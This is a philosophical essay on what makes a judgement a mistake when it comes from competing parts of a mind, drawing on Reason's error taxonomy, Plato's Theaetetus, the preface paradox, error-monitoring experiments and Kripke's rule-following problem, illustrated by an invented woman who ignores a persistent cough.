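# What counts as a mistake when a person's judgement comes from competing parts

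## What it means to call a judgement a mistake

A mistake is a judgement or choice that fails a standard applying to it, made by an agent who could have met that standard. In everyday cases, such as a driver taking the wrong exit or a doctor misreading a scan, it is clear who got what wrong. But a judgement can also come from several sources at once. Many philosophers and psychologists describe the mind as having parts, some of which may hold different beliefs or pull towards different goals, and people also take over judgements from families, colleagues and political groups with an interest in what they think. In these cases, it is unclear whose standard the judgement has to fail to count as a mistake, and whose mistake it then is. No single field covers this question, but parts of it are studied in epistemology (the theory of knowledge), the philosophy of mind and action, choice theory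 and experimental psychology.

### A definition and four requirements

Biologists often speak of mistakes, for instance when an enzyme puts the wrong building block into a strand of DNA, but Austin, Oderberg and Hill (2025) complain in *On the nature of mistakes in nature* that the philosophical literature has no systematic account of what a mistake is. On their definition, an agent makes a mistake when it is supposed to bring about a particular state in a particular circumstance and that state does not occur, either because the agent fails to produce it or because the agent produces another state instead. A traveller who arrives at the airport without a passport has made a mistake in this sense. A person's judgement is a mistake when the person should have reached a particular conclusion but reached a different one or none.

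The definition has to cover enzymes and owls as well as people, so it does not presuppose a single, reflective person. This makes it useful for asking about divided minds. Austin and colleagues call it a first pass that will not catch every case. They also draw four requirements from it, which hold up better than the definition itself.

One requirement is agency, meaning that a mistake has to originate in whoever makes it. A climber who sets out for the top of Everest without proper gear, training or a guide, and dies on the mountain, has made several mistakes. A well-prepared climber who dies in a sudden, unpredictable avalanche has made none. Agency in this sense doesn't require consciousness or deliberation. Plants have it and rocks don't, because plants start some of their own activity.

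A mistake also requires normativity, meaning that there is some state the agent ought to reach. Someone wandering through a forest with no destination cannot end up in the wrong place. (Whether nature contains such "oughts" apart from human purposes is a long-running dispute; Austin and colleagues think it does.) The agent must also have had an alternative state open to it. In their example, a pitcher plant that keeps its trap open in dry air loses the moisture it lives on. This is a mistake if the plant has a lid it could have shut, but not if it has no lid. Finally, the circumstances must be specified. Swinging a cricket bat wildly is generally fine when a ball is hurtling towards the wicket and generally not fine at the dinner table.

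For judgements, the alternative state is the difficult part, because people cannot simply choose their beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* lists the difficulty of believing at will among the features that theories of belief are meant to explain. So "she could have judged otherwise" presumably means only that she could have looked for more evidence, asked someone else, or given the evidence she already had its proper weight.

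### Luck, slips, ignorance, lies and disagreement

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished mistakes from accidents with two stories about donkeys. In one, a man means to shoot his own donkey but mistakes his neighbour's for it and kills that one. In the other, he aims at the right donkey, but the animals move as he fires and he kills his neighbour's. Philosophers have generally agreed that he shot the donkey by mistake in the first story and by accident in the second. Hansen and Chemla (2015), in *Linguistic experiments and ordinary language philosophy*, tested the stories on people recruited online, each of whom read only one version. Of those who read about the misidentified donkey, 96 chose "by mistake" and 22 chose "by accident". Of those who read about the moving donkeys, 65 chose "by mistake" and 58 chose "by accident", which is no clear preference. The answers differed between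 the stories, so people are responding to some difference, but ordinary usage is a less reliable guide to it than the philosophers assumed. The difference itself still seems real, since the man in the first story had a false belief about which donkey he was aiming at, while the man in the second judged correctly and hit the wrong donkey because the animals moved.

Researchers on human error also exclude luck. The psychologist James Reason's 1990 definition, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course reproduces, covers only failures that cannot be attributed to "some chance agency". A bad judgement can also turn out well by luck, as when someone drives home drunk and arrives safely.

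In *Agency and Mistakes*, the philosopher Santiago Amaya distinguishes the standards that behaviour must meet to be an action at all from those that an action must meet to succeed. A mistake meets the first but not the second. A person accused of a mistake can respond in two ways. They can dispute whether the action fell below any reasonable standard, by saying "I didn't know" or "it was too hard for me", or they can dispute whether it was properly their own doing, by saying "it was an accident" or "I couldn't help it". Both defences also arise for divided minds, where a person can make the second by attributing the action to their fear rather than to themselves.

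Slips need separate treatment because the judgement behind them may be sound. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason sorts errors by whether the actions went as planned. A physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5 has made a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney trouble carries out the plan exactly, but the plan is wrong. Reason calls only this last case a mistake. Amaya uses the word more widely to include what he calls performance mistakes, such as setting out for a milkshake at lunch and walking, out of habit, to the usual salad bar. Amaya's use is reasonable for actions, but Reason's narrower use is more helpful for judgements, since the person who ends up at the salad bar never judged anything wrongly.

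It also explains why disputes about mistakes are harder to settle than disputes about slips. A slip departs from the person's own plan, so it can be identified afterwards by comparing the action with the plan. In a mistake the plan itself is at fault, and people may disagree about what a good plan would have been. The Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety body, quotes Reason's remark that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods and remain a matter of debate even after someone has detected them. Whether an error is a slip or a mistake has little to do with how bad its consequences are. In Wales in 1982, what Reason would class as an absent-minded slip killed six people when a bus driver took a route he normally drove with a single-decker, forgot that he was driving a double-decker, and hit a low railway bridge.

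Ignorance alone is not a mistake either. A person with no view about the mass of the moon is not wrong about it. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observes in *The Ways of Error* (2009) that anyone can avoid false beliefs by suspending judgement on everything. But that person would also miss every truth, and Rescher counts a failure to accept truths as an error of omission. Ignorance can also lead to a mistake. In Reason's example, a junior doctor prescribes the usual dose to a patient with kidney disease because he does not know that such patients need a different one. He has made a mistake whether or not anyone should blame him for it. Rescher ties blame to whether the person ought to have known better, so someone who accepts a falsehood from a normally reliable authority is in error but not at fault.

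The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case. A liar does not take his own statement to be the case, so the statement is false without his judgement being false. If the lie works, the listener makes the false judgement. Self-deception is harder to classify as either a lie or a mistaken judgement. Rescher argues that nobody can coherently describe a person as both believing a claim and deeming it false, yet he allows that people may in a sense err deliberately where being right would be too painful.

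A disagreement does not by itself show that either side is mistaken, because it may be about taste. It is a fact that a particular reader finds parts of *Don Quixote* boring, but Rescher doubts that there is any fact about whether those parts are boring, and so sees no room for error. If two people contradict each other on a factual question, at least one of them is wrong, but the contradiction does not show which. The same holds when the disagreement is between two parts of one mind.

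### The standards a judgement can fail

Truth is the obvious standard for a judgement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a belief that snow is black is defective, while there is nothing wrong with imagining black snow.

Fitting the evidence is a different standard from being true, and a judgement can meet one without the other. Rescher separates substantive error, getting the wrong result, from procedural error, going about things the wrong way. A man who takes medical advice from his garage mechanic commits a procedural error even if the mechanic is right. When all the information a person has points towards a falsehood, she can reason from it without fault and still believe the falsehood.

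Rules of inference are narrower than evidence, since they concern only whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Rescher gives the example of arguing that anyone in New York is in America, a certain person is in America, and so that person must be in New York. The argument is invalid even if the person is in New York and the conclusion is true.

A judgement can also be a mistake because it fails to serve a person's goals. Rescher distinguishes intentions from interests. A driver who means to turn left but turns right has erred, even if the wrong turn saves her from a disaster. Rescher also recognises, besides the objectives people actually have, objectives they ought to have, such as physical and psychological well-being. Only someone who accepts this second group can accuse a person of practical error while conceding that she got exactly what she wanted.

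The last standard is biological function, which a heart fails if it does not pump. Austin and colleagues also describe an owl that misses a meal because it flees from a caterpillar whose body mimics a snake. They count the flight as a mistake. But if fleeing from everything snake-shaped keeps owls alive, the habit arguably serves its function even though it sometimes loses them a meal. The verdict then depends on whether one assesses the single judgement or the disposition behind it.

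Rescher describes a worker who must throw the left-hand switch when a light turns green and the right-hand switch when it turns red. The worker confuses red with green and also left with right, so he is wrong about both the light and the switch every time, yet he does the job perfectly. Whether he makes mistakes depends on whether the standard is the accuracy of his judgements or the success of his actions.

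A bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, so whether a judgement is biased also depends on the standard. In a playground example from Reason, someone is asked a string of questions with the answers oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, and then asked what the white of an egg is called. The vast majority say "yolk". Their answers are wrong in a predictable direction, which distinguishes a bias from scattered error. But Reason also thinks that falling back on a familiar, frequent response is a sensible policy for a mind that has to guess. The habit behind "yolk" may therefore be fine if the goal is to answer quickly and usually well, even though the answer shows a bias when measured against truth.

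### Parts of a mind

People say "part of me wants to go, and part of me wants to stay at home" without committing to any theory. Taken almost literally, the phrase means that the mind includes several components that act independently, each with its own beliefs and goals. Kaj Sotala describes this idea in an entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, and calls the components "subagents". Sotala also offers a weaker reading, in which a part is only a set of beliefs and a single system uses different sets at different times. On that reading, someone who is confident at the office and hopeless at three in the morning is one agent drawing on different beliefs at different hours.

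What a mistake could be depends on which reading we choose, whether or not minds actually divide in either way. On the strong reading, a part may meet the agency requirement by itself. This is not hard to grant, since Austin and colleagues set the requirement low enough for plants to meet. The part could then make a mistake that the person as a whole does not make. On the weaker reading, there is only the person, and her failing might be that she judged without using half of what she knew.

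Sub-agents often come up in connection with akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. A procrastinator, for example, thinks she should start an essay but does not. Sotala suggests that disagreement between sub-agents may be involved, but Amaya mentions two accounts that need only one agent. In Alfred Mele's account, a person forms an intention contrary to her considered judgement, and in Richard Holton's, a present intention conflicts with an earlier resolution to resist temptation. On any of these accounts, the akratic person's judgement may be correct, and her failure is that she does not act on it.

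### Mara's cough

Mara, an invented person, has had a cough for eight weeks and has concluded that she doesn't need a doctor. Her dread of bad news, her wish to keep working and her friends' distrust of doctors all pushed her towards that judgement. She is not lying when she says she doesn't need a doctor. She has not slipped or shown akrasia either, because she is acting on the conclusion she reached. It would be akrasia if she thought she ought to ring the surgery but kept putting it off.

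Whether she has made a mistake depends on the standard. If the standard is truth, the answer depends on the state of her lungs, which nobody has examined. If the cough clears up by itself, her judgement may turn out to be true, though one could still object that it came more from dread than from evidence. If the standard is her goals, the answer depends on which ones. She has had eight weeks without bad news or days off for appointments, but her health, if she cares about that too, may have suffered. And if her fear was so strong that she could not have concluded anything else, her case begins to resemble that of the pitcher plant with no lid.

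The error may belong to someone or something other than Mara. Suppose, on the strong reading, that the fear belongs to a part of her whose goal is to keep bad news away. So far that part has succeeded. The part whose goal is to keep her working may have miscalculated, because an untreated illness could keep her from work for far more days than an appointment would. If her friends sincerely believe what they say about doctors, the error could be theirs, and Mara has only inherited it. Or they may care more about having her on their side than about whether she is ill. Mara may have made a mistake even if all of these influences succeeded on their own terms, and one of them may have gone wrong without her being mistaken.

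## The argument that no judgement is wrong by its own lights

When Mara concluded that she didn't need a doctor, the conclusion looked right to her, whatever led her to it. A sceptic can argue from this that if every judgement meets the standards of the process that produced it, and a person's judgements come from several such processes, then calling one of them a mistake may only mean that a different process would have produced a different judgement. The argument has the following steps.

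1. A mistake is a judgement that fails a standard.
2. To be the person's own mistake, the judgement has to fail a standard that the person holds.
3. At the moment of judging, the standard the person holds is the one that the judging process applied.
4. A process issues only judgements that pass its standard.
5. So no judgement is a mistake when the person makes it.
6. A later verdict that it was a mistake comes from another process, perhaps a rival one, whose standard has no better claim to be the person's.

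A judgement is wrong "by its own lights" if it fails the standard that the judging process applied at the time. According to step 5, in effect, this never happens and no other standard counts. Step 6 is meant to rule out the obvious objection that people discover their mistakes afterwards.

Each premise has some appeal. The thought behind premise 2 is that if a neighbour tells Mara she was wrong to eat pork, and Mara doesn't share the neighbour's religion, the neighbour hasn't found a mistake of Mara's. Premise 3 is attractive because it's hard to say where else the person's standard could be at that moment. Premise 4 looks almost trivial, since a process that registered its own output as wrong would presumably have produced something else.

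Suppose Mara judged out of fear that she didn't need a doctor, and the fear was sensitive only to whether a conclusion would keep bad news away. Her judgement meets that standard. If she decides a month later that she was wrong, the new judgement may come from worry about her health, and the sceptic will ask why the worry should count as correcting the fear.

### Protagoras and Socrates

Much of this argument goes back at least to Plato's *Theaetetus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. In it, a young mathematician called Theaetetus proposes to Socrates that knowledge is perception. Socrates connects this with the doctrine of Protagoras, a famous teacher of the previous generation, that "man is the measure of all things", which he takes to imply that things are, for each person, just as they appear to that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus*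 gives Socrates' example of a wind that is cold for someone who feels cold and not cold for someone who doesn't. In the translation on Perseids, a website of classical texts, such a perceiver is "an infallible judge". The doctrine fits the wind well, because there may be no fact about whether it is cold beyond how it feels to people, but it fits Mara's cough badly, because the condition of her lungs doesn't depend on what she thinks about them.

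Socrates then raises dreams. A man who dreams that he is flying seems to have a false appearance, which he corrects when he wakes up. The defender of the doctrine answers that the sleeper and the waker are different people, each with appearances that are true for him. On this theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person is the same only where the combination of a perception and a perceiving is the same. This takes premise 6 to its limit, because every later verdict now comes from somebody else. It protects every appearance from correction, but it leaves nobody who lasts long enough to hold a standard from one moment to the next. That makes the theory awkward for a sceptic who wants to talk about the standards a person holds.

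Socrates also complains that if each man's opinions are right, refuting other people is a "tedious and enormous piece of folly" (in Benjamin Jowett's translation), and nobody has a reason to pay Protagoras for lessons. A determined follower of Protagoras could accept both conclusions. But it would be odd for him to keep trying to argue anyone out of the belief that people make mistakes.

The best-known reply in Plato's dialogue is that the doctrine undermines itself. In the version on Perseids, Socrates argues that some opinions are false whether human opinions are always true or only sometimes true. This follows directly if they are only sometimes true, and if they are always true, then most people are right in believing that some people hold false opinions. Theodorus, an older mathematician, remarks that Protagoras "ascribes truth to the opinions of others" who contradict him.

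Socrates' argument succeeds against the claim that all opinions are true without qualification. But Protagoras said that they are true for the person who holds them, and Socrates omits this qualification at the crucial point. With it restored, the doctrine is true for Protagoras and false for his opponents. That isn't a contradiction, but it gives his opponents no reason to agree with him.

The sceptic in the numbered argument can reply in a similar way. She claims only that no judgement is a mistake by a standard the person holds, not that all judgements are true, so she can say that the common belief in human error is false without being anyone's mistake. But then a judgement can meet the person's standards and still be false, even though most people judging a matter of fact are trying to get it right.

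Socrates has a less famous but stronger argument against the view that no judgement is wrong by its own lights. In Plato's *Theaetetus* (on Perseids), he says that lawmakers pass a law because they think it will be advantageous, and Theodorus agrees that they are often wrong. Advantage is the lawmakers' own standard, and they judged that the law met it when they voted. But whether the law is advantageous depends on what happens over the following years, not on how confident they were. Socrates's other example is closer to Mara's case. A layman expects to come down with a fever, a doctor expects that he won't, and the layman's temperature will later show who was right.

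### How a false judgement is possible at all

*Theaetetus* also contains a puzzle about how anyone could judge falsely by taking one thing for another. If I know both things, it is hard to see how I could confuse them, and if I don't know one of them, it is hard to see how I could be thinking about it. For example, someone who adds seven and five and gets eleven has taken eleven for twelve, even though he seems to know both numbers.

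One answer Socrates tries is that possessing knowledge differs from having it, which Plato explains with a cage full of birds. A man who has caught the birds possesses all of them, but he has in his hand only the one he has just grabbed. Someone who gets a sum wrong possesses the right bird but has grabbed another. Socrates isn't satisfied, because it seems strange that someone should be led into error by knowledge he has in his hand, and the dialogue ends without settling the matter.

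This is a poor theory of arithmetic, but the distinction is useful against the sceptic. According to premise 3, the standard a person holds is the one the process applied at that moment. If people can possess knowledge without having it in hand, they can presumably hold a standard without applying it. A bookkeeper who adds up a column in a hurry may accept that the total should match the receipts but not check it against them. If it doesn't match, her judgement passes the only test she applied but fails another she accepts. This doesn't refute premise 3, since the sceptic may deny that an unused standard counts as the bookkeeper's own. But the sceptic needs an argument for that, and the numbered steps don't include one.

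### Standards nobody has to hold

Premise 2 is stronger than the agency requirement. Austin and colleagues count the owl's flight from the caterpillar as a mistake, although the owl has no opinion about what it is supposed to do. On their definition, premise 2 is false. The sceptic can reply that owls aren't persons, and that more is required for a mistake to be a person's own than for it to be an owl's.

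A gambler believes that black is due after a long run of red, and has never heard of the rule that the spins of a fair wheel are independent. Premise 2 is more plausible if it requires him only to hold some standard that his judgement fails, and not the particular rule he breaks. If he had to accept that rule, knowing less about probability would give him fewer ways of being mistaken, and someone who knew nothing about it could hardly go wrong at all, which is hard to believe. He does hold at least one standard that his judgement fails, because he wants to know whether black is now more likely. If believing a claim is taking it to be the case, anyone with a belief about a matter of fact already has a stake in whether it is true.

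With premise 2 in this weaker form, step 5 relies heavily on premise 4. A process that issues only judgements it registers as meeting its standard can still be wrong about which ones meet it. To conclude that no judgement is a mistake, the sceptic needs the much stronger claim that whatever a process registers as meeting its standard does meet it. This claim holds if the standard is simply "seems right to this process now", though Wittgenstein objected that if whatever seems right is right, we can no longer talk about being right. The claim doesn't hold if the standard is truth, fit with the evidence or correct arithmetic.

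### Moore's paradox and the preface paradox

The stronger claim can look better than it is because it sounds absurd to call one of your own current beliefs false, even when it is false. In the 1940s, the British philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it would be absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining" or "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't". Yet both sentences could easily be true, since people often fail to notice the rain or believe in rain that isn't there. The absurdity also disappears when the tense or person changes. "I believed that it was raining, but it wasn't" and "She believes that it is raining, but it isn't" are both ordinary remarks.

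On a common explanation, someone who sincerely asserts that it isn't raining expresses the belief that it isn't, which clashes with her report that she believes it is. The problem comes from her asserting the sentence, which can still be true of both the weather and her state of mind.

When Mara judges that she doesn't need a doctor, she cannot regard that judgement as false while still holding it. Her sister can say "Mara thinks she doesn't need a doctor, but she does", and if the sister is right, Mara's belief is false while she holds it. Mara's inability to regard her belief as false therefore doesn't show that it is true. If it did, the sister's belief would also be true, since she can't regard hers as false either, and two contradictory beliefs about the same cough would both be true.

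Moore's paradox concerns one belief at a time, but people can be much more critical of their beliefs as a whole, as the philosopher David Makinson showed in 1965 with what is now called the preface paradox. Suppose someone writes a long book and believes every claim in it, because she has checked each one. In the preface she writes that the book no doubt still contains errors. This is sensible, because if the book makes 300 claims, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

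It is a paradox because each of her beliefs seems reasonable, yet they cannot all be true. Either at least one of the 300 claims is false or her remark in the preface is, so we can tell without opening the book that she believes something false. Philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable person can hold beliefs that conflict in this way.

In either case, she now believes that some of her present beliefs are false. The sceptic might answer that the preface comes from a separate process, one that estimates how often authors get things wrong. Perhaps it does, but then the challenge comes while she still holds those judgements, and it may not come from a rival, because an estimate of her error rate can serve the same wish to get the book right. The author cannot identify a particular claim as false and go on believing it. The preface therefore shows that she has made an error without showing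 which of her judgements is wrong.

### Catching an error as it happens

Premise 4 is also partly a claim about psychology. If a process issues only what it registers as passing, people should not produce a response that they are already registering as wrong. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested something close to this with fast choice tasks. Patrick Rabbitt (1966) had people respond to a continuous series of signals, choosing from four responses in one task and from ten in two others. He found that both their errors and their corrections were 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than equivalent correct responses. According to *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, people in his ten-choice task corrected all of their errors without any feedback, and outside cues did not change how quickly they did so.

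Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2020), in *Errors and Action Monitoring*, review later work and say more cautiously that people correct most of their errors. A typical task asks them to press a button with the right thumb when a light is blue and with the left thumb when it is yellow. In one experiment they review, corrections came on average 179 milliseconds after the error, while a normal correct response took 382 milliseconds from the signal. Muscle activity starts at least 70 milliseconds before a thumb press registers, so these corrections must have been under way by about 110 milliseconds after the error. That seems too fast for someone to look at the signal again and start over. In other studies, some corrections come after as little as 40 milliseconds, and it isn't clear that those involve detecting the error. The right response may just have arrived later than the wrong one.

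Scalp recordings give a second kind of evidence. Wrong responses produce a brief negative voltage over the front and middle of the head, called the error-related negativity. Vidal and colleagues report that it starts about 35 milliseconds after the muscle behind the wrong press becomes active, before the press registers, and peaks shortly afterwards. It also appeared in a patient whose nerve damage deprived her of sensory feedback, so it doesn't depend on feeling the thumb move. Sometimes the muscle of the wrong thumb contracts too weakly to press the button, and the correct thumb presses instead. In one study, people stopped 93 per cent of their wrong starts in this way when aiming for accuracy, and 71 per cent when aiming for speed.

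None of this requires the person to be aware of the error. Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues asked people to look away from a cue that suddenly appeared on a screen, and to press a button if they thought they had looked towards it (*Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, 2001). People often looked towards the cue, corrected their gaze almost at once and did not report an error. The early signal was sizeable whether or not they had noticed the error, but a later, slower signal was much stronger when they had.

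In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025), 33 volunteers saw a row of seven letters and pressed one of three keys for the letter in the middle, while the letters on either side always called for a different key. After every response they pressed another key to say that it had been correct, that it had been wrong or that they were unsure. The main results come from the 21 people who were good at detecting errors in the hardest condition, so they somewhat overstate how well people detect their errors. When the middle letter was visible, these 21 people recognised 85 per cent of their errors and were unsure about 8.7 per cent. They called only 0.53 per cent of their correct responses errors.

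In the hardest condition a jumbled pattern replaced the middle letter entirely, so the volunteers had no way of knowing the right answer. They did know that a response matching the side letters was always wrong, and they recognised 81.6 per cent of these errors. The early brain signal was absent, but the later one appeared between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the response. Like the author of the preface, the volunteers could tell that something was wrong without being able to say what would have been right, but they could also tell which response was wrong.

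People sometimes feel that they knew about an error before they made it. In *Are errors detected before they occur?* (Di Gregorio, Maier and Steinhauser, 2020), people indicated which way an arrow pointed while other arrows distracted them. Without feedback, they recognised about 97 per cent of their errors. In the version that let them answer "I don't know" about the timing, they felt that they had known before the key press in 59 per cent of cases. This may be an illusion in which people become aware of the error later but place that awareness at the moment of the press. The researchers had also told people in advance to expect such feelings.

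### What the experiments do to premise 4

People do produce responses that they, or something in their brains, are already registering as wrong. This would refute premise 4 if it covered every output of a mind, but the sceptic was talking about judgements. A hurried press on the wrong button is usually a slip in Reason's sense, and the person may never have judged that the light was yellow. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Dehaene, Posner and Tucker in which the early signal appeared after slips but not when people correctly carried out the wrong plan. Mara's situation is much closer to carrying out the wrong plan.

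The sceptic may also say that a separate monitoring process caught the error, so the process that produced the response never failed by its own lights. The evidence for this is mixed. Steinhauser and colleagues (2008) compared models of error detection and favoured one in which people detect errors by noticing their own internal corrections. On that account, the process that answered too early may have continued and reached the right answer. Dumsky and colleagues, however, conclude that there are two independent monitoring systems. Even if there are two, both check the response against the same instruction and neither benefits at the other's expense, so a correction from a second process does not have to be a correction from a rival.

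The errors that people missed are stronger evidence against the sceptic than the ones they caught. If the 21 volunteers recognised 85 per cent of their errors and were unsure about 8.7 per cent, they must have called the remaining 6 per cent or so correct. Calling a response correct is a judgement, not a slip of the thumb. They had accepted the standard and just applied it, and they wrongly judged that the response met it. The early brain signal is fallible in the same way. In an experiment by Scheffers and Coles that Nieuwenhuis and colleagues describe, the signal was large after some correct responses that people felt sure were wrong, and small after errors that they felt sure were correct.

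In all of these tasks, the experimenter fixed the right answer in advance and the volunteers agreed to aim for it. The results show that a person can fail a standard that she plainly holds and has just applied, but they can't show which standard is hers when nobody has given her an instruction, or when several parts of her support different judgements.

### What remains of the argument

The sceptic is right that nobody can make a judgement and at the same time regard it as false. She is also right about any judgement whose only standard is how things seem to the person making it, such as, perhaps, the judgement that the wind is cold. Neither point makes Mara right about her cough, so step 5 does not hold for judgements in general.

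A narrower version of the argument is harder to dismiss. If the fear's only standard was keeping bad news away, the judgement may actually have met that standard, not just seemed to. We can then call it Mara's own mistake only if truth or her health was also her standard at that moment, even though the process that produced the judgement used neither. Premise 3 rules this out, and neither Moore's paradox nor the thumb-press experiments settle whether that premise is correct. Premise 6 is unsettled for a similar reason. When Mara changes her mind in a month, she may have learned something about her lungs, or a different part of her may have prevailed, and either could feel to her like discovering that she had been wrong.

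## What fixes the standard a judgement can fail

If the standard of Mara's fear was keeping bad news away, the fear met it, but something has to make that its standard. Suppose we know only what the fear tends to do. For weeks it lets through only comforting conclusions, and then one night it lets through the conclusion that she is dying. We could say that the fear failed that night, or that its standard was always more complicated, perhaps "keep bad news away until that night", and that the fear met it. If a process's standard is whatever the process is disposed to let through, nothing it lets through can ever fail. The sceptic then wins, but only because we have counted whatever happens as meeting the standard.

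A process can go wrong only if something other than its own tendencies sets the standard for what it should do. Philosophers have looked for the source of that standard in the person's past intentions, in other people's agreement and in biological history.

### Wittgenstein's diary

In section 258 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary about a sensation and writing "S" on each day it occurs. The diarist can't define "S" in words, because the example concerns a language that only its speaker could understand. (As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* points out, a secret code wouldn't qualify, since other people could in principle break it.) Instead he concentrates on the sensation while he writes the sign, and so points to it inwardly.

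Wittgenstein asks what this ceremony achieves. A definition is supposed to settle how someone will use a word later. The diarist says his ceremony does this, because he uses it to impress the connection between sign and sensation on himself. But that can only mean that he will remember the connection correctly in future, and nothing in the example gives "correctly" a meaning apart from how things strike him at the time. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so Wittgenstein concludes that "here we can't talk about 'right'".

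Suppose the diarist first writes "S" on Monday and writes it again on Thursday. If "S" means whatever he is feeling now, Thursday's entry can't be false, because the feeling it reports also gives it its meaning. If "S" means the sensation he named on Monday, a definite link between the sign and that sensation must already have existed on Monday, because remembering can't create one. Wittgenstein compares relying on memory here to buying several copies of the same morning paper to check that its reports are true.

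A common objection is that the argument confuses having a standard with being able to check it. A thermometer on the sea floor can read two degrees too high even if nobody ever finds out. Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, notes that Wittgenstein shows at most that the diarist can't tell being right from seeming right, not that there is no difference. Garrett gives this objection little weight, since it would be odd for a language to contain distinctions of meaning that its only speaker could never draw. He is more impressed by Crispin Wright's suggestion that the diarist could check after all. Suppose the diarist names several sensations and notices that S1, S2 and S3 always come in that order. If he has an S3 straight after something he called S1, he has reason to think he misclassified the earlier sensation.

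On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, this misses the point, because the doubt was whether the diarist's ceremony gave "S" a meaning in the first place, not whether his memory is reliable. A diarist with three signs has the same problem with each of them. Every reading of these passages is controversial, though, and the objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that a standard must be checkable.

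On either reading, the diary entries can be wrong only if something other than the diarist's impression determines what "S" applies to. Wittgenstein later supposes that an instrument shows the diarist's blood pressure rising whenever he writes "S". An entry can now be wrong, because the instrument may show no rise when he writes "S". But then "S" may as well mean that his blood pressure is rising, and it no longer matters whether the sensation was "really" the same each time.

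Other people understand the word "doctor", so Mara's judgement isn't private in this way. The diary raises a problem for a different claim, that a part of her mind has a standard that is only that part's own sense that all is well.

### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke extended the problem to words that everyone shares. He presented it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and many scholars doubt that Wittgenstein would have accepted it.

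Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, so the exact figure doesn't matter.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you say 125. A sceptic tells you that, given what you have always meant by "+", you should have said 5. According to her, you meant "quus", which works like this:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both plus and quus. For example, 12 and 10 make 22 either way. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and that your memory is perfect. She only asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

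The sceptic can question whether learning a method settles what you meant by addition. Suppose you learned to add two numbers by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic can reply that by "count" you meant "quount", which fits all your past counting just as well. The sceptic can make the same reply to any further rule you offer to interpret "count".

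A more promising answer is that you were disposed to say 125 all along, and would have said it last year if anyone had asked. One difficulty is that some numbers are so long that a person would die before taking them in. Nobody is disposed to give their sum, and what you meant by "+" might differ from addition only for those numbers. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that a disposition can cover cases that will never arise. A glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would not first have to change in order to break there, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. We can learn little about her present dispositions from what she would do with that brain.

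The more important difficulty is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and gives 28 as the answer to 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith adds badly, but if she means whatever function her answers fit, she means one that gives 28 for 19 and 19, and she is calculating it flawlessly. By the same reasoning, nothing would count as a bias, because any systematic departure from one standard could be reinterpreted as perfect conformity to another.

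Restricting the dispositional answer to what Smith would say under ideal conditions makes it circular if those conditions are the ones in which she gives the sum. It would then assume that she meant addition, which is what it was supposed to establish. Kripke objects more generally that an account of meaning has to explain what a person should answer if she is to stick to what she meant, and her dispositions only determine what she will answer.

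### Whether a community can supply the standard

Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, proposes that we stop looking for a fact inside the individual that settles what she means. We may say that Smith means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough, and if her wrong answers look like failed additions and aren't as bizarre as answering 5 to 68 + 57. Other people's answers are then the standard her own can fail to meet. Someone who has lived alone on an island since birth has no such standard, so on this view whatever seems right to him is right.

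This fits the way children learn arithmetic, but it may only move the problem from the individual to the community. Blackburn pointed out that a community's dispositions are finite too, and that if whatever seems right to the islander is right for him, the same is true of the community. Wright (1984) similarly held that the community ultimately does no better than the private speaker when it comes to objective meaning. Garrett thinks a satisfactory account should allow that all of us could go "off the rails" in our use of a word. The account may also be incoherent, because under Kripke's proposal there are no facts about which rule anyone is following, yet it includes a rule for when to call someone an adder.

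Agreement seems to settle what a word or sign means. Smith learned "+" from other people and uses it in dealing with them, which is a good reason to treat it as the addition sign and her 28 as an error. But agreement about a word can't settle how many marbles are in a heap or whether someone's lungs are healthy. If all of Mara's friends think she doesn't need a doctor, they may mean the same thing she does and make the same mistake. A community is even less help with her fear, because the fear doesn't involve a learned word that could be misused.

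### The disjunction problem

Thoughts raise a similar difficulty, even in animals that have no community to correct them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. Suppose this involves a mental representation, a state of her brain that stands for something. She has made an error only if the representation means "cat" rather than "cat or crumpled paper".

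The American philosopher Jerry Fodor made this point against theories on which a representation means whatever reliably causes it. Horses cause people to think "horse", but on a dark night some cows do too. If causes fix the meaning, the thought means "horse or cow on a dark night", and a person who thinks "horse" while looking at a cow in the dark is correct. The same problem arises with Smith's 28. Philosophers call it the disjunction problem, because adding the cause of any error to the meaning with an "or" makes the error correct.

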